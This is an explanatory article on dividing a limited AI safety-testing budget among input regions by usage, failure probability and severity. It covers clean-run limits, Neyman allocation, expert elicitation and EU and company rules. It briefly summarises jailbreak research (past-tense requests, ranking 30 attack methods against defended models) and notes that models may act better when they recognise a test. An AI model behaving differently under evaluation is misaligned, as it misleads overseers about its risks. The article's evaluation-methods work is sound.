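# Dividing a limited AI evaluation budget among input regions by risk

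## The problem: more possible inputs than tests

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI system by giving it inputs, recording what it does, and grading the results for harmful behaviour. A language model accepts almost any text, so evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of what users will later type and must decide how many tests to give each kind of input. One way is to divide the possible inputs into groups, judge how likely and how serious a failure is in each, and run more tests on the groups that seem riskiest. Evaluators make these judgements before they have the test results, and a wrong judgement can make the final result less precise or even false.

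### Why nobody can test everything

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) has about 10^47 possible inputs that are only ten tokens long. Testing each input once would also not be enough, because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then a set of dangerous instructions.

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day, yet a set of 2,000 tests drawn from the same traffic has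 only a 0.2% chance of containing one. The variety of possible inputs also makes failures harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, and mentions that researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Short questions with an automatic grader cost almost nothing to run, so evaluators could run millions of them, but testing agents is much more expensive. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports one project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 each. Longer tasks cost more. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark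 for coding agents, one run cost about $6 with GPT-6 Astra and about $14 with Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long AI research tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $3.9 to $89.9 depending on the model. At the highest average, 2,000 tests would cost about $180,000.

Cutting test runs short saves money but changes what the test measures. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model that AISI tried could finish one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. A test with a lower token limit would have made models that can complete the attack look incapable of it.

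Grading can use as much of an evaluation budget as running the tests. Experts who graded work for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, took over an hour on average for each comparison. At that rate, 2,000 comparisons would take one expert about a year of working time. An automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other (66% versus 71% of the time), though 71% is itself a modest standard.

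### The terms

A *test* is one graded run of the system on one input. The *budget* is the number of tests the evaluator can run.

An *input region*, which statisticians call a *stratum*, is one of the non-overlapping groups into which all possible inputs are divided. Its *usage share* is the fraction of real use that falls in it. Its *failure probability* is the chance that one test drawn from it shows the harmful behaviour. Its *severity* is how bad one failure there is, on a stated numerical scale. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent and gave a failure 1 point if the task only required looking something up and 5 if it involved an irreversible action. They fixed these scores before the first run and did not revise them after seeing results, so how often the agent failed could not affect the severity scores.

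A region's failure probability is an average, so it can hide large differences between prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts 150 times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. About 7.5% of the responses were unsafe, and all of those came from 1,554 of the prompts.

The *prior* is what the evaluator believes before testing about usage, failure probability and severity. A region's *risk weight* is the number derived from the prior that sets that region's share of the budget. The *allocation* is the number of tests each region gets.

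An *estimate* is a value computed from test results to approximate an unknown true value, such as the failure rate across all real use. Repeating the evaluation with fresh tests would give a somewhat different estimate. *Bias* is the estimate's average error over such repetitions, and *variance* measures how much the estimate scatters around its own average. The square root of the variance, the *standard error*, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the estimate. Running more tests of the same kind reduces the variance but does not change the bias. If an evaluator skips a region and counts its failures as zero, more tests in other regions will not remove the resulting bias.

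### Estimating, finding and ruling out

The right allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. One aim is to *estimate* how often the system fails in real use, or how much harm it does per use on average. Another is to *find* failures so that developers can fix them. The third is to *rule out* a danger above a set level, for instance by showing that a model gives usable weapons advice less than once in a thousand attempts.

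Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have long made a similar division. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It connects the estimate with acceptance and certification. These tasks can overlap. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method built to estimate the probability will also find failures, including the most likely one, and so do all three tasks at once.

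That may hold when a simulator takes little compute to run. With language models, a small budget can be enough to estimate the failure rate but still miss many failures. Broadwater and Broadwater measured an unsafe rate of 7.50% when they ran each prompt 5 times and 7.54% when they ran it 150 times. But the number of prompts known to fail rose from 771 to 1,554, so stopping at 5 runs would have missed half of them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury make the same distinction. For estimating average accuracy, it can be best to spread tests over many tasks with few repeats, but for finding serious failures, it is better to concentrate them.

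Ruling out a risk is the most demanding aim, because failing to find the risk is not enough. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team (a group that searches for vulnerabilities) finds none. They also report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stopping an evaluation early is hazardous when the events it looks for are rare. The software in AISI's *Optimal stopping* ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, but requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success can be what the test is meant to find.

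### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose an evaluator draws n tests independently from a region with failure probability p. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

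Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − p) = −2.996/n. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Medicine has used this shortcut for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of a clean run if the system fails 0.1% of the time |
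|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that fails one time in eight can still pass twenty tests in a row. Testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs, meaning runs without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests and finds that showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean tests, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Of eight widely used test suites, seven are large enough for the 1% limit, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small for 0.1%.

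The 95% means that evaluators who always compute their limit this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which would also depend on the prior.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many paraphrases of a few templates. By Kaur's figures, 25 variants per template with a correlation of 0.1 between their results reduce the effective sample to about 29% of the nominal one, so 300 tests count as roughly 88 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. The automatic judge in Broadwater and Broadwater caught 76% of the failures that a human grader marked. With such a judge, 300 clean tests support a limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%. Finally, the tests have to come from the inputs that the claim is about. If they almost never reach the region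 where the harm occurs, as Kaur notes, a clean result puts no limit on the harm in real use.

### Four regions and 2,000 tests

In this example, which uses fictitious numbers, an evaluator has a budget of 2,000 tests for an AI assistant whose use falls into four regions. The most common use and the worst failures are in different regions, which is when the choice of allocation starts to matter. Severity is measured in units of one ordinary failure, and a failure in region C or D is as bad as a hundred in region A.

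| Region | Usage share | Failure probability | Severity | Failures per use | Harm per use | Tests in proportion to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00090 | 0.0009 | 1,800 |
| B: security-related coding | 0.08 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00080 | 0.0080 | 160 |
| C: biology and chemistry | 0.019 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.00038 | 0.0380 | 38 |
| D: long autonomous tasks | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.00010 | 0.0100 | 2 |
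| All use | 1 | | | 0.00218 | 0.0569 | 2,000 |

Each region's failures per use equal its usage share times its failure probability, and multiplying by severity gives its harm per use. Summed across regions, the overall failure rate is 0.218%, or about one use in 459, and the severity-weighted harm is 0.0569 per use. The evaluator is trying to estimate these two true values without knowing the table. Region A produces 41% of the failures but less than 2% of the harm. Regions C and D together produce 84% of the harm from 2% of the use.

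The last column shows the allocation in proportion to use, which is also what a random draw from usage logs gives on average. It is simple to analyze because the fraction of tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate without any correction. But the evaluator should expect only about 4.4 failures in the whole round, and the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, nearly half the failure rate.

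The estimate of harm is worse. One failure in C or D adds 100/2,000 = 0.05 to it, almost the entire true value, and in about 38% of rounds the tests find no failures in either region. In those rounds the estimate averages 0.009, less than a sixth of the true value. The other rounds overestimate harm by enough on average to make the estimate unbiased, but an evaluator who runs only one round can't average out the errors.

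Region D gets two tests. Even though its failure rate is 10%, there is an 81% chance that both tests pass. Two passes give an upper limit of 78% on the failure rate, which rules out almost nothing. To support a claim that D fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator would need 299 tests there, all of them passing. If tests are allocated in proportion to use, D gets 299 tests only when the total budget reaches 299,000. The evaluator could instead assign 299 of the 2,000 tests to D, but only someone who already suspected a problem there would think to do so.

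## Estimating risk weights before testing

Region D gets only two tests when the allocation follows usage alone. To justify more, the evaluator needs evidence that failures there are frequent or serious, and a rule that turns this evidence into a number of tests. Writing the rule is much easier than finding good numbers for it, and nobody has reliable data for some of them.

### From three estimates to a number of tests

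The most obvious risk weight is expected harm, which is usage share times failure probability times severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact together and to divide mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. Expected harm is a sensible guide to what to fix first, but when the aim is to measure harm, tests are most useful where their results are hardest to predict, which gives a slightly different weight.

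Write W for a region's usage share, s for its severity, p for its failure probability and n for its number of tests. The estimate of total harm adds up W × s × (measured failure rate) over the regions. A single pass-or-fail test has variance p(1 − p), so the region contributes

W² s² p(1 − p) / n

to the variance of the total. One more test lowers this contribution by about W² s² p(1 − p) / n². If an extra test would lower the variance more in one region than in another, the evaluator gains by moving tests there. At the best allocation the reduction is therefore the same everywhere, which happens when n is proportional to

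W × s × √(p(1 − p)).

For small p this is close to W × s × √p. The formula assumes that every test costs the same. In the four-region example it gives these allocations:

| Region | Usage share | Severity | √(p(1 − p)) | Weight | Tests by this weight | Tests in proportion to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.90 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 141 | 32 |
| B: security-related coding | 0.08 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 394 | 281 |
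| C: biology and chemistry | 0.019 | 100 | 0.140 | 0.266 | 1,317 | 1,336 |
| D: long autonomous tasks | 0.001 | 100 | 0.300 | 0.030 | 148 | 351 |

The table uses the true failure probabilities, so it shows what an evaluator with a perfect prior would do. An evaluator with a different aim needs a different weight. For example, usage share may not matter to an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger, because that takes the same number of tests without a failure in a region however few people use it.

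### Why some errors matter more than others

Because of the square root, a hundredfold error in failure probability changes the weight only about tenfold, while the same error in usage share or severity changes it a hundredfold. If the evaluator estimates that region D fails 0.1% of the time when it really fails 10% of the time, and has everything else right, D gets 17 tests instead of 148. If the only error is instead setting D's usage share or severity a hundred times too low, D gets 2 tests.

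Taking the square root does not help when the estimated failure rate is zero. An evaluator who is sure that the system never fails in a region will not test it there, and so will get no results that could correct the belief.

Errors that multiply every region's weight by the same factor do little or no damage, because the allocation depends only on the ratios between weights. Experts who overstate every severity threefold will produce the same allocation as experts who get them all right, but overstating some severities more than others can distort it.

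After testing, the measured failure rates replace the prior estimates of failure probability. But the evaluator still calculates total harm by multiplying those rates by the assumed shares and severities, so errors in these assumptions carry over into the total.

### Usage share: logs and their gaps

A developer whose product is already in use can estimate each region's share of conversations by sorting a random sample of logged conversations into regions and counting them. This is precise for common regions, but rare ones require a large sample. Among 10,000 conversations, a region with a 0.1% share appears about ten times on average, and in roughly 98% of such samples the count lies between 4 and 17.

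Sorting errors can be worse than sampling errors. Suppose an automated classifier correctly assigns every conversation that belongs in region D, but also assigns 1% of all the others to D. D's estimated share is then 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and its allocation rises from 148 tests to roughly 940, with most of the extra tests taken from region C. Reading a hundred of the conversations assigned to D would reveal the problem, because only about nine would belong there.

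Test results are hard to interpret without an estimate of how often users make the requests being tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of tests passed. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in estimated risk.

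A new product has no usage logs. The developer can use logs from an older product, but people use new systems differently. A simple chatbot's logs, for example, contain no long autonomous tasks. Developers who release a model for download cannot see most of its use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the most advanced models, lists some partial substitutes for logs, such as monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. For models not yet released, it tells developers to test under the conditions they expect, based on the products they plan to build the model into and existing products that use similar models.

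Misuse is even harder to count, because the people responsible try to hide it. Bengio and colleagues report that scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remains limited.

### Failure probability: results from earlier models

Developers usually test each new version of a model, so the previous version's results are a natural first guess at the new version's failure rates. Even a small set of results can be useful. If the old model failed 4 out of 40 tests in a region, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 24%. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about eight, but the weights they produce differ by a factor of only about 2.6.

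If the old model passed all 40 tests, an estimated failure rate of zero would remove the region from the next evaluation. A common fix is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, which makes the estimate 1 in 42, or 2.4%.

The larger worry is that the old results no longer apply. Evidence on this comes from red-teaming, where testers know many methods of getting past a model's safeguards but have too little time to try them all on every harmful request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of deciding which methods to try first. The researchers first measured the success rate of each method in a fixed set of 30 on 50 requests. They then tested the scheduling approaches on other requests, using three target models and allowing five tries per request.

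When the researchers tried the methods in order of past success rate, they succeeded within five tries on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 90% of those to Gemma-4-26B and 77% of those to GPT-5.2. With a random order instead, the success rate fell by 26 to 49 percentage points depending on the model, averaged over budgets of one, three and five tries.

They then added defences to GPT-5.2 but kept the old ranking. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the testers succeeded within five tries:

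| What decided the order | No added defence | Check of the user's intent | Consistency check | Detector of harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77 | 62 | 51 | 19 |
| Past rates and feedback | 77.6 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Past rates and an AI model's advice | 79 | 67 | 54 | 28 |
| All three | 79.8 | 67 | 55 | 34.6 |

At least 15 percentage points of the fall in success from 77% to 19% were due to the stale ranking, because putting the same methods in a better order raised success against the detector from 19% to 34.6%. The full fall does not measure how stale the ranking was, since a good defence lowers success whatever the order. With the detector in place, the method that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the most successful.

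Feedback here means that the results on earlier requests changed the order for later ones. In one version, the researchers treated each method's past success rate as if it came from five tries, regardless of the actual number, and added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A method with a past rate of 60% started with 4 successes and 3 failures, for an estimated rate of 57%. Ten failures in a row would lower that estimate to 24%. Evaluators can discount an older model's failure rates in the same way, especially after a change in safeguards, and run a pilot to check whether the old rates still hold.

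This flexibility hurts performance when the history is accurate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, feedback lowered first-try success from 92% to 86%, and on Gemma-4-26B from 59% to 50%. The method picks its order partly at random to learn about alternatives, which wastes some tries when the original order was already good.

Past test results can also be too favourable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its recorded failure rate is too low, and a weight based on that rate carries the error into the next evaluation.

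### Threat models and expert judgement

For dangers with no record of past failures, evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might use the system to cause harm and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends beginning with the decision that the evaluation should inform. The evaluator then works out the relevant threats, specific scenarios, the capabilities an attacker would need, and the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

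In their example, the threat is a software developer who attacks the power plant or water system where they work. Such a person can already program and knows the site, so AI help with basic coding or finding public information about the target matters little. It matters more whether the AI can write malicious code that spreads between machines inside the network, so they would test that. They generally favour testing capabilities that remove a bottleneck for attackers, take over the hardest part of the work or let attackers operate on a much larger scale.

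A threat model shows which regions to worry about but gives no numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add them for nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculate expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The first two factors take the place of usage share, and damage corresponds to severity. The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each step of the attack.

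Experts supplied the numbers by following the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the material and makes estimates alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses its largest disagreements, and each expert privately estimates again before the organisers combine the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that nobody has to agree or change their mind. For every quantity, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

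The procedure takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI capabilities under discussion became more advanced. Part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement is still a problem for risk weights, because the quantities correspond to usage share and severity, and an error in either carries through to the weight in full.

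Nobody knows the true values, so it is hard to tell which experts were right. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a risk factor to a third of its level without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

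Larger panels reduce the influence of any one person but not the disagreement among experts. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their field, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Experts could revise their answers in two further rounds after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons.

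If organisations took no new precautions, experts on average put the chance of catastrophic results at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. They disagreed most about this top end of the scale. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty of the average and is a poor guide to how much individual estimates varied. On the broader question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). In that paper's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so the choice of experts can change the result.

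Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than forecasters with a good track record do. This would have little effect on the allocation if every panel exaggerated equally, but some panels may have been more alarmed than others. Experts rated only their own fields, so each risk had a different panel, with between 34 and 163 members.

A five-year probability of catastrophe already reflects how many people will use AI systems and how often the systems will fail, so an evaluator who puts it into the formula as p and then multiplies by usage share counts usage twice. The probability also depends on which safeguards the experts have in mind. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

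### Putting numbers on severity

Severity needs a scale whose numbers can be multiplied, so that a failure scored 100 is a hundred times as bad as one scored 1. Most benchmarks have no severity scale. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of these justify the distinctions with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

Scores from 1 to 5 are common but do not work in the formula. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average severity of dangerous capabilities was 3.49 and that of false information 3.44, a difference of less than 2%. If only catastrophic outcomes counted, and all counted as equally bad, dangerous capabilities would weigh 1.7 times as much as false information. The levels are also very wide. "Severe" covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion, so two risks with the same score can differ a hundredfold.

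Comparing different kinds of harm is even harder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equal values each death or grave injury at roughly $100 million. The thresholds for "catastrophic" in the expert survey are a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. Neither OpenAI nor Saeri and colleagues meant to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, but an evaluator who turns their definitions into severity scores adopts one, and the two rates differ about a thousandfold.

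More testing can't settle a question of this kind, because it is partly about values, but the evaluator can check how much the allocation depends on the answer. In the four-region example, raising the severity of C and D from 100 to 1,000 cuts the combined number of tests for A and B from 535 to about 70.

### Predictions from other AI models

A smaller, cheaper model can serve as a surrogate for the one under test. The evaluator runs the surrogate on many inputs from each region and uses its failure rates to predict where the larger model will fail more often. The two models' overall failure rates can differ, as long as the surrogate's rates across regions are roughly proportional to the larger model's.

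If a surrogate fails ten times as often as the real system in regions A, B and C, region C gets 1,395 tests instead of 1,317, which hardly matters. But if the surrogate is also too weak to get far with the long tasks in region D, it never does any harm there, and D gets no tests. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-2. The newer model can be worse for safety because it can do harmful work, such as weapon design, that the older one cannot. Surrogates are therefore least reliable for dangers that depend on advanced capabilities.

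Another option is to ask a language model which tests look most promising. In the attack-scheduling study, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, short descriptions of the 30 methods and the target, and asked it to rank the methods for each request. Without any record of past success, its ranking worked within five tries on 55% of requests to GPT-5.2, compared with 19% for a random order. With past success rates as well, its ranking worked on 79%, only two points more than following those rates alone. Its ranking helped more when defences had changed, as the table above shows. GPT-4o also used about 12,000 tokens per request to GPT-5.2, over three times as many as the attempts themselves, although about 90% of its input was repeated text that the system could store and reuse.

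An ordering like this doesn't provide the numbers needed for weights. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate such numbers while playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is about eleven times too small. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's.

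The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because five versions of one model are not very diverse. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. Models can produce such estimates quickly enough to cover thousands of quantities that no human panel would have time for, but evaluators should allow for a wide margin of error in estimates of usage share and severity.

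### What rules and company policies require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with highly capable models. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15.

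The chapter states that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and it sets different levels of evaluation for development and release. During development, companies run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at points they choose in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. Before release, they must carry out a full assessment, which must always cover four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

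The requirements for evaluations call for adequate computing power, staff and time, but don't specify a number of tests. They describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. They also call for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which gives some protection against threats that nobody thought of when setting the weights.

Companies can do less to assess a risk, and don't need outside evaluators for it, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This rule lets companies use an earlier model's results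 as a prior, with some protection against stale results. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

Developers' own policies mostly determine which dangers get serious attention. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's framework singles out capabilities whose potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria don't include how many people use a capability. That omission fits the aim of ruling out a rare disaster, but it would make the criteria a poor basis for estimating average harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of testing: frequent automated evaluations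 and occasional "deep dives" by experts. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework for legal requirements in the EU and California, and kept the earlier one as its foundation.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for regular Risk Reports and outside review. In the first report, Anthropic focused on a few especially salient catastrophic risks.

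How much testing a regulator may demand is a separate question, which Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) approach through the EU's legal principle of proportionality in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. Under this principle, a requirement must be suitable (it effectively serves a legitimate aim), necessary (no less burdensome measure would work equally well) and balanced (the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit). The paper calls for scientific methods for applying these conditions to AI evaluations, because regulators currently have little basis for deciding how much effort is justified.

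Calculating how many clean tests each limit requires can help in judging necessity. At $90 a test, the 299 tests for a 1% limit cost about $27,000 and the 2,995 for a 0.1% limit cost about $270,000, so a regulator who demanded the larger number would need a reason why 1% is not enough. Whether the tighter limit is worth another $240,000 is a matter of balance and depends on how bad a failure would be.

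## Stratified sampling: a set number of tests in each region

Stratified sampling is the simplest way to use risk weights. The evaluator fixes the number of tests in each region before testing starts, draws the tests at random within each region, and combines the regions' failure rates in proportion to usage to estimate the overall failure rate. If the usage shares are right and every region gets at least one test, a poor allocation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

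### The procedure and the estimate

The evaluator first divides the inputs into regions and finds each region's share of usage. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, recommends choosing the boundaries with an expert in the field, who may know that results differ by type of transaction or user. The evaluator then draws inputs at random within each region, so that each kind of request appears about as often as it does in that region in real use. Picking only the most dangerous-looking prompts would overstate the region's failure rate.

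If n tests in a region produce f failures, the region's measured failure rate is f/n. With W for usage share, as before, the estimate of the overall failure rate is the sum over all regions of

W × f/n.

To estimate harm, the evaluator also multiplies each term by the region's severity, s.

Over many repetitions, f/n averages out to the region's true failure probability p, whether n is 2 or 2,000. As long as every region gets at least one test, the whole estimate therefore averages out to the sum of W × p, which is the true failure rate. In the four-region example, leaving out region D would lower the average estimate of harm by 18%.

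The allocation does affect the variance. For the plain failure rate, the variance formula from the previous section loses its severity term and becomes the sum over regions of

W² σ² / n,

where σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of a single test. If the tests come from a fixed pool of N prompts in each region, without repeats, each term also shrinks by a factor of 1 − n/N, as Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, shows. This correction matters only when the tests cover a large part of the pool.

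Cochran illustrates the gain with the populations of 64 large American cities in 1930, which totalled 19.6 million. Estimating that total from 24 cities picked at random gives a standard error of 2.4 million. Putting the 16 largest cities in their own stratum and sampling both strata in proportion to their number of cities cuts the standard error to 1.4 million. Taking 12 cities from each stratum cuts it further, to 1.0 million, because the populations of the largest cities vary much more than those of the rest.

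Stratifying in proportion to use often helps little because AI failures are too rare. It guarantees that each region gets its proper share of the tests, but which tests fail within a region still depends on chance. In the four-region example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from this chance within regions, so stratifying with 1,800, 160, 38 and 2 tests lowers the variance of the estimated failure rate by only 1% compared with a plain random draw. A larger gain requires moving tests between regions.

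### Neyman allocation

At the best allocation, as in the previous section, one more test would lower the variance equally in every region. For the plain failure rate, this makes n proportional to Wσ. Scaling the numbers to add up to the budget, N, gives

n = N × Wσ / (sum of Wσ over all regions),

and putting this back into the variance gives its lowest possible value, (sum of Wσ)²/N.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (Kadane, 2005) reports that at least three others had anticipated the result, the earliest in 1883.

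For harm, n is proportional to W × s × σ, the weight from the previous section.

The table compares four ways of dividing the 2,000 tests. The true failure rate is 0.218%, and the true harm is 0.0569 per use.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Standard error of failure rate (percentage points) | Standard error of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 1,800 | 160 | 38 | 2 | 0.104 | 0.0485 |
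| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.133 | 0.0126 |
| Neyman, for failure rate | 1,445 | 405 | 135 | 15 | 0.088 | 0.0245 |
| Neyman, for harm | 141 | 394 | 1,317 | 148 | 0.243 | 0.0090 |

Neyman allocation modestly improves the estimate of the failure rate, giving the same precision as about 2,800 tests allocated in proportion to use. It improves the estimate of harm much more, reducing the standard error from 0.0485 to 0.0090. Matching that would take about 58,000 tests allocated in proportion to use. Even dividing the tests equally among regions, which requires no prior, removes most of the error.

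The allocation that is best for estimating harm is the worst of the four for estimating the overall failure rate. It puts only 141 tests in region A, so a single failure there adds 0.64 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is three times the true rate. An evaluator who needs both estimates has to compromise on the allocation or run two sets of tests.

Small departures from the optimal allocation increase the standard error only slightly. If the evaluator moves half of D's 148 tests to C, the standard error of harm rises by only 2%.

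### Why the raw failure count misleads

Under the allocation for harm, the evaluator should expect about 45 failures in 2,000 tests, a raw failure fraction of 2.26%. The true rate in real use is 0.218%, about a tenth of that. The tests fail more often because the evaluator concentrates them in regions where failures are common. Even the allocation designed for the failure rate gives a raw fraction of 0.48%, more than twice the true rate.

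Suppose the allocation for harm produces 0 failures in A, 4 in B, 26 in C and 15 in D, which is close to the average result. The estimated harm is then

0.08 × 10 × 4/394 + 0.019 × 100 × 26/1,317 + 0.001 × 100 × 15/148 = 0.0558,

only 2% below the true value. Dropping the severities gives an estimated failure rate of 0.129%, which is far better than the raw 2.25% but still 41% too low, because region A contributed nothing.

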